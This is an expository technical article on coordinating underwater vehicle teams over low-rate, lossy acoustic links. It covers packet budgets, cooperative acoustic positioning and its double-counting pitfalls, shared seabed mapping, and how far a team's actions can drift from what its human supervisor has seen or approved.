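# Decentralized coordination of underwater vehicle teams over low-rate acoustic links

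## Underwater vehicle teams and the messages they can exchange

An underwater vehicle is an uncrewed, untethered craft that runs its mission on onboard software. Engineers mostly call it an AUV (autonomous underwater vehicle), and navies often call it a UUV (uncrewed underwater vehicle). Many are shaped like a small torpedo, with a propeller and fins at the back and sonar, a depth gauge and a compass inside. By contrast, a pilot steers a remotely operated vehicle through a cable, usually with live video. Because an underwater vehicle has no cable, its software makes most decisions on its own, and people and other vehicles learn of them through short bursts of sound or after it surfaces.

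*Networking Autonomous Underwater Vehicles to Automize Cooperative Missions* (Plein, Danielis and Parzyjegla) lists submarine detection, mine reconnaissance, seafloor mapping and pipeline inspection among the uses of vehicle teams. Several vehicles can survey an area of ocean faster than one, which matters because the water changes during the survey. In submarine tracking, sensors in several places can locate a moving target better than a single sensor can. In mine hunting, one vehicle sweeps the seabed with side-looking sonar and marks objects that might be mines, and another with a camera or a finer sonar goes back to identify them. *The WHOI Micro-Modem* (Freitag, Grund and colleagues, 2005) describes a 2005 demonstration of this in Keyport, Washington. The vehicles sent an operator the locations of suspicious objects, with scores from three classification algorithms, and the operator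 then redirected two vehicles by acoustic command for a closer look at one target.

Navies still want this kind of work done without sailors nearby. In May 2026 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a $10 million prize challenge for finding mines again and neutralizing them while keeping ships and sailors at a safe distance (DIU, 2026). Ceder (2026), in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*, reported three winners in October and said the challenge had gone from open call to on-water tests in less than four months. British, American and Australian forces also used remotely operated and autonomous vehicles side by side to monitor seabed infrastructure, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026). Working side by side is much less demanding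 for the vehicles than deciding together, which depends on what they can send each other.

### Why sound, and how little it carries

Seawater absorbs radio waves. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 1,000 decibels per metre for wifi at 2.4 GHz and about 100 decibels per metre at 10 MHz. Every 10 decibels of loss divides the power by ten, so even at 10 MHz only one ten-billionth of the signal's power remains after a metre. Sound at 9 kHz loses about one decibel per kilometre to absorption. Light can carry far more data than sound, but usually over less than 100 metres.

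Satellite positioning fails underwater for the same reason as wifi, because its radio frequencies cannot penetrate seawater (Discovery of Sound in the Sea, *Underwater GPS*). Even a few centimetres of water can interfere with reception. Washburn, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *CougarTail & CUB*, found that their small research vehicles had to surface fully and turn a favourable way before they could get a fix, so they built a 10-centimetre mast to raise the antennas out of the water. A submerged vehicle falls back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and elapsed time, with an error that grows. Ramesh, Mann and Stumpf (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture*, point out that vehicles in a team may therefore have inconsistent estimates of where they are relative to their neighbours. A vehicle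 that receives an acoustic message can use the message's travel time to reduce the error in its position estimate.

An acoustic modem sends and receives data through water as sound. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 m/s in the ocean, though its speed varies with temperature, salinity and depth (Acoustics Today, 2020). A signal therefore takes about two seconds to travel 1.5 km and back. Schmidt Ocean Institute's *Coordinated Robotics* points out that network software written for fast links times out during such delays.

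The data rate is a tighter limit than the delay. The vehicles in Brigham Young University's research fleet shared 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bits per second (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research*, 2025). The slowest and most robust setting in Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Micro-Modem Software Interface Guide* (2013) sends one 32-byte packet at 80 bits per second, a rate Freitag and colleagues used over 2 to 4 km in very shallow water. Toward the upper end of recent field hardware, the nodes in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) run at 1,000 bits per second, with packets of up to 200 bytes and a stable range of 5.5 km. The Micro-Modem guide lists rates up to 5,388 bits per second, and Plein and colleagues quote 10,000 to 100,000 as typical of acoustic links, but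 the fleets and trials described here ran far below those rates.

Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *AUV Communications* describes the contents of a real 32-byte packet sent from a vehicle to a ship: one byte for the message type, six for horizontal position, one for heading, two for depth, two for height above the seabed, ten for the current goal and its coordinates, four for travel times to two navigation beacons, five for science data and one for timing. A supervisor, the person who is responsible for the team and receives its reports, can learn from this packet where the vehicle is and where it is going. The packet has no room for the reasons behind the goal or for what the vehicle has heard from its teammates.

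### Lost packets and turns to speak

The receiving modem discards any packet that fails an error check, so a damaged packet counts as lost. How many packets get through depends on distance, echoes from the surface and the bottom, and layers of water that bend sound away from the receiver. Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, measured packet delivery between two submerged vehicles off La Spezia in November 2025. At each distance, one vehicle sent 100 packets of 64 bytes over about eight and a half minutes. The other received 78 at 265 metres, 9 at 960 metres and 15 at 1,030 metres. The sender transmitted about 100 bits per second, so about 9 bits per second arrived at 960 metres.

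The crew then moved both vehicles to the depth where sound travels slowest, which should have improved the link. Reception rose to 17 and 15 packets at the two longer distances but fell from 78 to 35 at 265 metres. The modems' transducers were stronger in some directions than in others and nobody controlled the vehicles' relative headings, so a handful of trials is not enough to separate the effect of depth from that of orientation. The trials do show that reception can change greatly for reasons the crew had not planned. Simulations predict such changes poorly. The one that Cosimo and colleagues ran for the same water predicted almost no loss at 500 metres, but the sea trial lost 22 packets in 100 at 265 metres even before the vehicles changed depth.

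Acoustic links can differ widely in reliability, even between fixed nodes. In *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?*, Guo, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) put five nodes in a Chinese reservoir, all within range of one another, and found that 24% to 100% of packets arrived, depending on the pair and direction. For one pair, 89% arrived in one direction and 24% in the other. A vehicle that reliably receives a teammate's messages therefore cannot assume that the teammate receives its messages.

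Most underwater modems cannot send and receive at once, and two packets that overlap at a receiver can destroy each other. Listening for silence before sending, as wifi devices do, works badly when a packet already on its way needs another second or two to arrive. So vehicles commonly take turns, each transmitting in its own time slot while the others listen. A slot has to be long enough for the transmission, the longest travel time to any listener, and a guard time in which echoes die away (*BIND-USBL*, 2026).

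### The example team

Suppose a team has four vehicles and one surface relay, which is a buoy, boat or surfaced vehicle that passes messages between the acoustic network and a radio or satellite link. Here the relay connects the team to its supervisor. Each of the five transmitters has a 10-second slot, so a full cycle lasts 50 seconds. Each broadcasts one 32-byte packet to the other four in its slot. Sending the packet at 80 bits per second takes 3.2 seconds, and the sound takes another 2.7 seconds to reach a receiver 4 km away. The remaining 4.1 seconds allow for echoes and processing.

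Each listener loses half of all packets, independently of the other listeners and of earlier losses. This loss rate is higher than at La Spezia at 265 metres and much lower than at a kilometre there. Plein and colleagues describe a simulation of cooperative mapping that also dropped half its packets, though its vehicles sent up to 192 bytes every 10 seconds.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
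| Data sent by each transmitter | 256 bits ÷ 50 s | about 5 bits per second |
| Average time between packets received from a given teammate | 50 s ÷ 0.5 | 100 s |
| Chance that such a gap exceeds 250 s | 0.5⁵ | 1 in 32 |
| Chance that all four listeners receive one broadcast | 0.5⁴ | 1 in 16 |
| Chance that no listener receives it | 0.5⁴ | 1 in 16 |
| Chance that everyone receives everyone in one cycle | 0.5²⁰ | about 1 in a million |

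The last row means that a cycle with no losses would occur about once in 20 months of continuous operation, so any coordination method that needs such a cycle is useless to this team.

Information age is the time since the newest report a receiver holds was generated. Averaged over a mission, a vehicle's newest report from a given teammate is about 75 seconds old, plus a few seconds for sending and travel. This is more than half of the average 100-second gap between reports because a vehicle spends more of its time inside long gaps than inside short ones. If the relay sends the same order in five successive cycles, the chance that all four vehicles receive it at least once is (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴, or 88%, but the relay's packets carry little else for those 250 seconds.

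The assumption of independent losses is optimistic, because some links in the reservoir and off La Spezia were bad for a whole trial. A vehicle on such a link misses most of what its teammates send. At the 9% reception rate measured at 960 metres, the average gap between packets from a teammate would grow from 100 seconds to more than nine minutes.

### Who makes the decisions

In centralized coordination, one computer, often on a ship, collects the vehicles' reports and sends orders to each vehicle. In leader-based coordination, one vehicle in the team directs the others, and in some designs another vehicle takes over if the leader stops transmitting. In decentralized coordination, each vehicle decides what to do using its own sensors and any messages it has received.

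Real fleets mix these arrangements. Durrant and colleagues call their experiments centralized, but the centre is a lead vehicle in the water, which polls each follower in turn for a 28-byte status report and moves on if no answer comes within four seconds. A human operator follows the traffic through a fixed acoustic beacon, and in 2025 the only order the operator could send was to abort the mission. The Micro-Modem itself does not require a master, and any member of a network may transmit at any time. The guide suggests that vehicles could answer status queries at the start of a mission and then be "left to interact asynchronously".

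That last arrangement suits underwater work best, since no single lost link can stop the whole team. It is also the hardest to supervise, because a decision that two vehicles reach between themselves may be stored only on board until they surface, whereas an order from a central computer exists in at least one place where a person can read it.

### Three pictures of one mission

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* that low data rates and long delays "fragment shared belief states" in teams of underwater robots. In practice, at least three pictures of the mission exist at once. Each vehicle builds its own from what it has sensed and the packets it has received. The vehicles' common picture contains only what is in every vehicle's own picture, and no vehicle can determine it directly because none knows exactly what the others have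 received. The supervisor's picture combines the plan approved before the dive with the packets that have since reached the relay.

Suppose vehicle 2 of the example team has a contact on the seabed, which is a single sonar detection that may or may not come from a real target. Vehicle 2 broadcasts the contact's position once. The probability that the other three vehicles and the relay all receive the message is 1 in 16, and the probability that none of them does is the same. With probability 7 in 16, at least one vehicle receives the message but the relay does not, so the supervisor doesn't learn of the contact. In the remaining 7 cases in 16, the supervisor learns of the contact but at least one vehicle does not receive the message.

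Suppose vehicle 3 received the packet but the relay did not. Vehicle 3 leaves its search lane to inspect the contact. The supervisor's screen still shows it in its lane, and at 1.5 m/s it can be 150 metres away from there before the next report gets through. Whether this is a problem depends on the approval, which is the supervisor's permission for a stated action or for any action within stated limits. The detour is permitted if the supervisor agreed beforehand that any vehicle may turn aside for a contact. If the approval covered only the search lanes, vehicle 3 has, without anyone on the surface knowing yet, acted outside its permission.

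The gaps between the vehicles' own pictures and their common one limit how well the team can work together. For example, two vehicles may inspect the same contact, or each may leave it to the other. The gap between the vehicles' pictures and the supervisor's limits human control. It contributes to drift, which engineers can measure as the difference between what the team is doing and what its supervisor last saw or approved. Better algorithms can narrow the first set of gaps without narrowing the second. They may even widen the second, because a team that coordinates well on a few bytes can do more between reports to the surface. How far, then, can the team's decisions move from anything a human supervisor has seen or approved, and which methods keep that distance within known limits?

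## How vehicles fix each other's positions by sound

Dead reckoning estimates position by adding up successive movements, so small errors in speed and heading accumulate until the next satellite fix. *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Bahr, Leonard and Fallon, 2009) puts typical errors at 0.5% to 2% of the distance travelled for a vehicle with a Doppler velocity log, a sonar that measures speed over the seabed from the change in pitch of its echoes. The log only works within a few hundred metres of the seabed. Large and expensive inertial systems can reduce the error to 0.1%, while a vehicle with only a compass and a speed estimate can be off by 20%.

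At 1.5 m/s, a vehicle in the example team covers 5.4 km in an hour. By then its position error would be 27 to 108 metres with a Doppler log, and up to about 1.1 km with a compass and a speed estimate. *Closed-loop one-way-travel-time navigation using low-grade odometry* (Claus, Kepper and colleagues, 2017) reports errors of that size for vehicles in Monterey Bay that estimated their speed from the propeller setting. When the researchers recomputed the tracks using satellite positions only at the start, the typical (root-mean-square) error of dead reckoning was between 444 and 1,500 metres.

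Surfacing for a new fix removes the error, but it interrupts the mission, can be dangerous and is impossible under ice. Vehicles can instead measure their distances to each other, using packets that the team sends anyway.

### Range from travel time

Before the dive, each vehicle sets its clock to satellite time. Later one of them broadcasts a packet at an agreed instant, with its estimated position, its depth and the uncertainty of the estimate. Each listener records when the packet arrived and computes

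range = speed of sound × (arrival time − transmission time)

Sound travels through water at about 1,500 m/s, so a packet that took two seconds to arrive came from 3 km away. Calculating distance this way is called one-way travel-time ranging, and its advantage is that a single broadcast gives a range to every vehicle that receives it. In the example team, each transmission starts at the beginning of its time slot, so receivers can get the transmission time from the schedule. Each vehicle receives an average of two of its four neighbours' packets per 50-second cycle, and gets a range from each.

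The clocks have to agree closely, because a clock error of one millisecond causes a range error of 1.5 metres. Walls and Eustice (2015), in *An Origin State Method for Communication Constrained Cooperative Localization*, used a temperature-compensated crystal that drifts by about a millisecond in 14 hours, which is accurate enough for a day's work. They also cited the 2013 specification of a chip-sized atomic clock, which listed a drift of less than a millisecond in 5,000 hours, or about 208 days. Four years later, Claus and colleagues wrote that manufacturing and ageing problems had lowered expectations for the clock.

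Vehicles without synchronized clocks can use two-way ranging, in which one vehicle sends a query, another replies, and the first calculates the distance from the round-trip time. But each pair needs its own exchange, so the time between range measurements grows with the size of the team. In the *BIND-USBL* simulations, each vehicle likewise got position fixes from surface craft less often as more vehicles shared the channel.

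An error in the assumed speed of sound affects both methods. If the assumed speed is 1% too high, the calculated range for a true distance of 3 km will be 30 metres too long, however accurate the clocks are.

### One range leaves a circle

A range alone places the listener somewhere on a sphere around the sender. Pressure sensors measure depth accurately, so the listener can use the difference between its depth and the sender's to convert the slant range into a horizontal one, which narrows its position to a circle.

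Movement narrows this down. Suppose a vehicle hears the stationary relay at a horizontal range of 1,000 metres, travels 210 metres due west by dead reckoning (150 seconds at 1.4 m/s), and hears the relay again at 890 metres. With the relay at the origin and the vehicle's first position at (x, y), the two ranges give

x² + y² = 1,000²

(x − 210)² + y² = 890²

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 600, and y is then 800 or −800, so the vehicle was 600 metres east of the relay and 800 metres either north or south of it. If dead reckoning is accurate to within a few hundred metres, it rules out one of the two positions. Otherwise, the vehicle has to turn or the sender has to move to one side before a third range can show which is correct. A sender that moves between broadcasts helps as much as a moving listener, because the circles then have different centres.

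A vehicle that drives straight away from the relay keeps measuring its distance along the same line and gets almost no information about its error across that line. In trials with a Bluefin vehicle and two robotic kayaks, Bahr and colleagues had the kayaks try to position themselves so that their ranges to the vehicle crossed at 90 degrees. The vehicle received about 60% of the positions it requested, roughly one a minute. The kayaks had difficulty holding this formation when the vehicle's straight legs were short, because information about its turns reached them too late.

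A range alone places a vehicle somewhere on a circle around the receiver. A receiver with several hydrophones can also measure the direction of the sound, which shows where on the circle the vehicle is. *Raspi²USBL* (2025) describes a sea trial in which such a receiver on a surface vessel tracked a vehicle in real time at a depth of about 20 metres. This method requires an extra sensor array and an accurate heading to turn the measured direction into a bearing.

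### Counting the same evidence twice

The senders described so far get their positions from a satellite. Submerged senders are harder to use, because their position estimates may depend on earlier ranges to the vehicles now listening.

Take two stationary vehicles on an east–west line, with perfect ranges between them. Vehicle 1 has a position estimate with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and happens to be wrong by 30 metres. Vehicle 2 has lost its position altogether, so it takes vehicle 1's position, adds the range and adopts the result. It is now wrong by the same 30 metres, with the same stated uncertainty of 20 metres. Then the two exchange positions again. Each converts the other's position into an estimate of its own and finds perfect agreement with what it already had. Software that treats the two estimates as independent combines them by the usual rule,

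1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

which halves the variance at every exchange.

| Exchanges | Stated standard deviation | True error | True error ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | 30 m | 1.5 |
| 1 | 14.1 m | 30 m | 2.1 |
| 2 | 10 m | 30 m | 3 |
| 4 | 5 m | 30 m | 6 |
| 6 | 2.5 m | 30 m | 12 |

The system has received no new measurement of the pair's position since the start. Yet after four exchanges, the stated uncertainty implies about a two-in-a-billion chance of an error as large as the actual one.

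Understating the uncertainty also weakens later corrections. Suppose vehicle 1 gets a new, independent position measurement that has a standard deviation of 10 metres and happens to be exactly right. With its true uncertainty of 20 metres, the vehicle would move its estimate 80% of the way to the measured position (20² ÷ (20² + 10²)) and cut its error from 30 metres to 6. With a stated uncertainty of 5 metres, it moves the estimate only 20% of the way (5² ÷ (5² + 10²)) and is still 24 metres off.

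In a larger team, information can pass from vehicle 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1, and a position sent with its uncertainty does not show that route. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which concerns aerial robots over the sea, lists relayed information as one cause of such hidden dependence. Other causes are shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common assumptions about how a target moves.

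Covariance intersection is the cautious remedy. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂ (the two-dimensional version of the variance), by giving them weights that add up to one:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), software usually picks the ω that minimizes the resulting uncertainty, measured for instance by the trace or determinant of P. In the example with two vehicles, both variances are 400, so the result is 400 for any ω, and the stated uncertainty stays at 20 metres however often the vehicles exchange estimates.

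The drawback of covariance intersection is that it discounts new evidence as much as old. If the two estimates had been independent, the correct answer would have been 14.1 metres. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the method's results as pessimistic because it cannot exploit independent information. In one dimension, the result is never more certain than the better of the two inputs. The method helps more when the inputs are uncertain in different directions. If one estimate is good to 5 metres north–south and 40 metres east–west, and the other is the reverse, covariance intersection gives 7 metres in both directions, compared with 5 metres if the two were known to be independent.

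Two conditions limit the method's use underwater. First, its error estimates are only as reliable as those of its inputs. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states the guarantee for inputs whose errors are not already understated. Second, the formula combines complete position estimates, while a single acoustic range only places a vehicle somewhere on a circle. Walls and Eustice noted that earlier uses of the method for cooperative positioning needed both range and bearing.

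### The origin state method

A better solution, if the packets can carry enough information, is to track which errors are shared. Walls and Eustice worked out how to do this for teams in which one vehicle, the server, has good navigation or surfaces for satellite fixes, and the others, its clients, listen.

A client that receives only the server's current position is prone to another form of double counting. If the server's reported position was 10 metres too far east at one broadcast, it is probably still about 10 metres too far east at the next. A client that treats the two errors as independent will average them and underestimate its uncertainty. To avoid this, it needs the server's successive positions and the correlations between their errors. This history grows throughout the mission, so the server cannot keep sending all of it.

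In an earlier method, described in *Decentralized Extended Information Filter for Single-Beacon Cooperative Acoustic Navigation* (Webster and colleagues, 2013), the server sent only what it had learned since its previous broadcast, and the client added this to its own estimate. The result matched that of a central computer exactly, provided that every packet arrived, because each update built on the one before. Webster and colleagues tested the method afterwards on recorded data, using only the broadcasts that had been received.

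In the origin state method, each packet instead links the server's current position to an older one, the origin, which the client already holds. For example, a server using only dead reckoning might report in its first packet that it is 100 metres east of the origin, with a variance of 4 m², and in its third that it is 400 metres east, with a variance of 16 m². If the second packet is lost, the client can subtract the first report from the third to find that the server moved 300 metres between those broadcasts, with a variance of 12 m². This works because the third packet also covers the movement that the lost packet described. Satellite fixes complicate the algebra because they also improve the estimate of the origin, but the client can still work out the server's movement between the packets it received.

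The client ends up with the server's track at the times of the broadcasts it received, as if the server had never recorded the others. It combines this track with its own dead reckoning and the measured ranges to get the estimate that a central computer with both vehicles' data would have produced. Clients do not have to acknowledge the packets they receive, so one broadcast serves any number of them.

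The subtraction becomes numerically unstable when the origin is very old, so the server moves the origin forward from time to time. Each broadcast also contains a second link, from the previous origin to the present one, so that a client that missed the new origin can recover. A client that missed both origins can ask for a recovery packet.

Walls and Eustice tested the method in seven field trials totaling more than 12 hours, with one underwater vehicle as the server and another vehicle and a boat as clients. The server broadcast about once a minute, and the clients received between 32% and 63% of its packets. In the first trial, they deliberately moved the origin too often to force recovery requests. No client needed one in the remaining 11 hours. The clients used 554 primary links, 62 backup links and 2 from a third slot, so about one packet in ten would have been useless without the backup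 and third-slot links.

The clients reproduced the server's track to within a millimetre. This difference measures how faithfully the acoustic link carried the information, and it would be just as small if the server's own position were 50 metres wrong. The accuracy of a client's position estimate depended on the server's path relative to the client. When the server kept crossing the client's path, the client's estimate was close to one from a network of fixed seabed beacons, although the client received at most one range a minute and the beacons could supply six. When the server followed behind, the error across the direction of travel was less well controlled.

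The example team could not use the method as it stands, because one link takes 60 bytes and the team's packets hold only 32. The researchers' modems sent three 64-byte frames at a time. Split over two of the team's packets, a link would take two cycles to send and would arrive complete only a quarter of the time, or once every 400 seconds on average. If the backup link were sent too, all four packets would have to arrive, which would happen about once every 53 minutes. A faster modem setting solves this where water conditions are good enough to use it.

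### Acknowledgements and teams of equals

The origin state method passes information only from server to client, so the server does not benefit when a client surfaces and gets a good fix. Designs that give all vehicles the same role remove this restriction, but they must control double counting by other means.

In one approach, vehicles confirm what they have received. *Decentralized Cooperative Trajectory Estimation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Paull, Seto and Leonard, 2014) describes an earlier scheme by Fallon and colleagues that distributes selected measurements to the whole team at a rate chosen before the mission. If the link is worse than planned, unsent data piles up and the method fails. In 2009, Bahr and two colleagues instead had each vehicle keep a set of separate estimates and record where the information in each came from. This prevents overconfidence, but Paull and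 colleagues call the estimates overly conservative.

Their own scheme combines acknowledgements with the subtraction described above. Each vehicle records the last broadcast that each teammate has confirmed, and sends its change of position since then. It adds the ranges it has measured, any new satellite fix, and one acknowledgement bit per teammate. If an acknowledgement is lost, the sender treats its packet as lost too and keeps measuring its change of position from the older broadcast, and the receiver subtracts the part it already has. Lost packets therefore never make later packets longer, but adding vehicles to the team does. For four vehicles, the full message contains about 43 numbers, which would not fit into 32 bytes even at one byte each.

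Paull and colleagues tried this on navigation logs from real dives in Nova Scotia, with simulated ranges and messages. Even when only 20% of packets arrived, position uncertainty grew much more slowly than without communication. In one run, a vehicle surfaced twice for satellite fixes, and its submerged teammate got most of the benefit. Because the acoustic link was simulated, the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform when links stay bad for a whole mission, as some did off La Spezia.

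Vehicles can also do without acknowledgements if each passes on only what its own sensors have measured. A vehicle never relays what it learned from others, so that information cannot return to its source by another route. *An Architecture for Cooperative Localization in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Walls and Eustice, 2015) reports a trial of such a network with two vehicles and a boat, which ran for an hour and a half with 37% to 87% of packets arriving. The uncertainty on board one vehicle was only slightly larger than a central computer would have achieved. The difference comes from ranges that other pairs measured and did not share. For this reason, Walls's thesis, *Cooperative Navigation for Low-bandwidth Mobile Acoustic Networks* (2015), calls the server–client method exact and the peer method approximate.

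Besides aiding navigation, acknowledgements give the supervisor a record of which vehicle received what, and when. Methods that work without acknowledgements are more robust, but with them a server cannot tell from its own data whether a client has had a usable range for the past half hour.

### Field results in 2025 and 2026

These methods are now about a decade old, and recent field work has concentrated on making them cheap. In *ASV-Aided AUV Navigation*, Turrisi, Duecker and colleagues (2025) ran a small underwater vehicle on three missions in the Charles River, totalling 3.1 km and 53 minutes. Three robotic surface boats supplied positions and two-way ranges. The core sensors and modems for all four craft cost about $10,500. The researchers compared six ways of combining the data by measuring the vehicle's position error when it surfaced. The error averaged 19.7 metres with dead reckoning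 alone. With ranges from all three boats, the average varied little between methods, from 9.0 to 9.6 metres.

The choice of boat mattered much more. With a single boat, the average error ranged from 8.9 to 21.1 metres. The vehicle swam only a metre deep. The researchers computed all these estimates afterwards from recorded data, so the trial does not show what happens when a vehicle steers by them.

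Durrant and colleagues equipped their low-cost fleet for the same kind of research and took it on more than twenty field operations in Utah to tune the vehicles, test their individual navigation and show that they could communicate and collect synchronized data. These steps have to come before any measurement of cooperative accuracy. *BIND-USBL* (2026) uses simulation and leaves field tests for later. On this evidence, cooperative positioning with two to four craft over a few hundred metres is well established, with an accuracy of around 10 metres using inexpensive equipment. Larger submerged teams, operating at kilometre ranges and losing half of their packets, have been studied mostly in simulation.

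### Agreement on a wrong position

Ranges between vehicles depend only on their relative positions. If the whole team is 30 metres further east than it calculates, every range within the team still matches the calculated value, so the vehicles can exchange packets for hours and reach near-perfect agreement without detecting the shift. To detect it, they need a reference outside the team, such as a satellite fix, a fixed beacon or a seabed landmark whose position is already known.

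A range from a wrong reference position makes a vehicle's estimate worse. In a 2016 trial by Claus and colleagues on a pond in Massachusetts, one vehicle started its mission before the navigation software on the boat and on a second vehicle had a valid position, though their modems were already transmitting. The clocks and modems worked as designed and nobody had attacked the system, but the first vehicle accepted two ranges from false positions. Its estimate took around 1,500 seconds to come back to within 50 metres of the truth. Its typical error over the mission was 51 metres, and this fell to 27 metres when the researchers removed the two bad ranges and recomputed the track.

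A position estimate can fit the measured ranges closely and still be far off. On one of Turrisi and colleagues' missions, a boat lost its connection to shore and stayed in a poor position relative to the vehicle. The estimate made using only that boat matched the last fifth of the ranges to within 2.3 metres, but the vehicle surfaced 40.8 metres from its estimated position. Dead reckoning alone would have been 28 metres off. The boat's poor position is the more likely cause of the large error. The mission also apparently had no ranges in its last 200 seconds, which would have added some error, but estimates using either of the other two boats alone were less than 8 metres off at the end of the same mission.

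Layers of water with different temperature and salinity bend the path of sound, which can cause range errors across a whole team at once. Kogucki and Papalia (2026), in *Characterizing Refraction-Induced Ranging Bias in Underwater Collaborative Localization*, simulated eleven floats in two Arctic regions with such layers. The average range error was under 5 metres in both regions, but individual ranges were up to about 100 metres too long or too short. The positioning software assumed that range errors had a standard deviation of one metre. Vehicles that share such an assumption will all overestimate the accuracy of their positions, and more communication will not correct this.

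The surface relay can detect part of the error in the vehicles' reported positions. It gets its own position by satellite, so it can compare its measured range to each vehicle with the range implied by the vehicle's reported position. If a vehicle is 1,000 metres due east of the relay and its reported position is off by 30 metres to the east, the two ranges differ by 30 metres. If the vehicle is due north instead, the same error changes the range by only 45 centimetres, which is too little for any practical system to detect. The relay therefore needs to receive signals from vehicles in different directions, and it must be programmed to make the comparison.

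Without such a check, the supervisor can receive reports that are recent, consistent and precise but wrong. The age of a report doesn't reveal the error, because a report one second old contains it too. Suppose the supervisor has approved a search up to a certain line, and the vehicles stay 15 metres inside it, three times their stated uncertainty of 5 metres. If the team is actually 30 metres further out than it reports, a vehicle at the edge of the search is 15 metres beyond the line, while every report that reaches the surface places it inside.

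## How vehicles build a shared map from small packets

Vehicles can sometimes use a rock on the seabed to detect a position error that the whole team shares, which ranges between teammates cannot reveal. If a vehicle records the rock's position soon after a satellite fix and again when it passes an hour later, the difference between the two positions shows how far its dead reckoning has drifted. A teammate can use the same rock to correct its own position if it has received the rock's position and recognizes the rock.

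In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a vehicle uses one calculation to estimate its path and the positions of the features it detects, because an error in either estimate causes an error in the other. A feature is any object or shape that the software can recognize again.

Suppose a vehicle sees a rock, travels a loop during which its dead-reckoning error grows to a standard deviation of 10 metres, and sees the rock again. The sonar measures the rock's position relative to the vehicle to within about a metre each time, but the second sighting puts the rock 12 metres east of the first. Since the rock has not moved, nearly all of the difference must be navigation error. The software weighs the variances,

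correction = 12 × 10² / (10² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 11.8 m

and moves the vehicle's present position 11.8 metres west. If the error built up steadily, positions halfway round the loop move by about 6 metres, and the features that the vehicle saw from there move with them.

Matching a feature on one vehicle's map to a feature on another's works in the same way. The vehicles do not need to be near the feature at the same time or have synchronized clocks, but one has to send the other feature data to match.

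### Why vehicles cannot share images

In *Above and Below* (McConnell, Shariati and colleagues, 2026), one raw image from a sonar with a 30-metre range takes up 1,978 kilobits. It would fill about 7,700 of the example team's 256-bit packets. At one packet every 50 seconds, a vehicle would need four and a half days to send the image, even if every packet arrived. JPEG compression cuts this to about four hours, but the vehicles in the paper's tests stored a new scan every five or six seconds.

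Shared mapping can also exceed the capacity of a radio link. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) compared the capacity measured in the field with the amount of data that land robots' mapping software would exchange if there were no limit. Demand eventually exceeded capacity, and the robots needed to exchange more data when their maps overlapped more.

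### From a sonar image to a feature packet

*Communication-Constrained Multi-AUV Cooperative SLAM* (Paull, Huang and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for vehicles that survey the seabed with sidescan sonar. This sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides and builds up an image line by line as the vehicle moves. Onboard software searches the image for shapes and acoustic shadows typical of mine-like objects. It links each detection to the vehicle's position at the time of the pulse, which reduces the image to a few coordinates per object.

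The vehicle's own estimate still contains a position for every moment of the dive, along with everything it has learned from teammates. Before sending, the software leaves out the teammates' information, which prevents double counting. It then removes the vehicle's intermediate positions while keeping their effect on the uncertainty of what remains:

H_R = H_RR − H_RM H_MM⁻¹ H_MR

H is the information matrix, the inverse of the covariance. M stands for the positions to remove, and R for the current position and the features.

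For example, a vehicle travels in a straight line from a known point and, halfway along, uses sonar to measure the distance to a rock. Each half of the journey adds 4 m² to the variance of the vehicle's position, and the sonar measurement has a variance of 1 m². After the software removes the halfway position, the vehicle's present position has a variance of 8 m² and the rock's position has a variance of 5 m². The two errors are correlated because an error in the first half of the journey shifts both position estimates by the same amount.

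Sending these links takes a lot of space because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Ten features and a vehicle position form 55 pairs. But leaving the links out makes estimates look more certain than they are. For the midpoint between the vehicle and the rock, a receiver that treated the errors as independent would calculate a variance of (8 + 5)/4 = 3.25 m², when the correct figure is (8 + 5 + 2 × 4)/4 = 5.25 m².

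Paull and colleagues therefore replace the linked uncertainties with independent ones that stay as close as possible to the original without making any combination of positions appear more certain than before. In this example, variances of 12 and 9 m² meet this condition and give exactly 5.25 m² for the midpoint. However, they can overstate the uncertainty of other quantities. The receiver now calculates a variance of 21 m² for the distance between the vehicle and the rock, instead of the correct 5 m².

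As in the acknowledgement scheme for sharing positions, the vehicle sends everything relative to where it was when it made a broadcast that its teammates have confirmed receiving, but the packet also contains the features found since that broadcast and their uncertainties.

Adding a vehicle to the team hardly lengthens the packet, because no vehicle passes on its teammates' features or the ranges it has measured to them. Lost packets don't cause a backlog either, but new features keep adding to the packet until a confirmation arrives. During a long silence, the packet barely grows over bare sand but can fill up over a field of boulders. The software also has to start from the oldest of its teammates' confirmations, so one teammate on a bad link lengthens everyone's packets.

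In the example team, a teammate confirms a broadcast only if the packet arrives and the acknowledgement gets back, which happens one time in four. With three teammates, the oldest confirmation refers to a broadcast about seven cycles back on average. In those six minutes or so, the vehicle covers about 500 metres. If it finds a feature every 100 metres, it has five to report. At two bytes per number, its position, heading and their uncertainties take 18 bytes, and each feature takes another 10. The total is 68 bytes, but the team's packets hold only 32.

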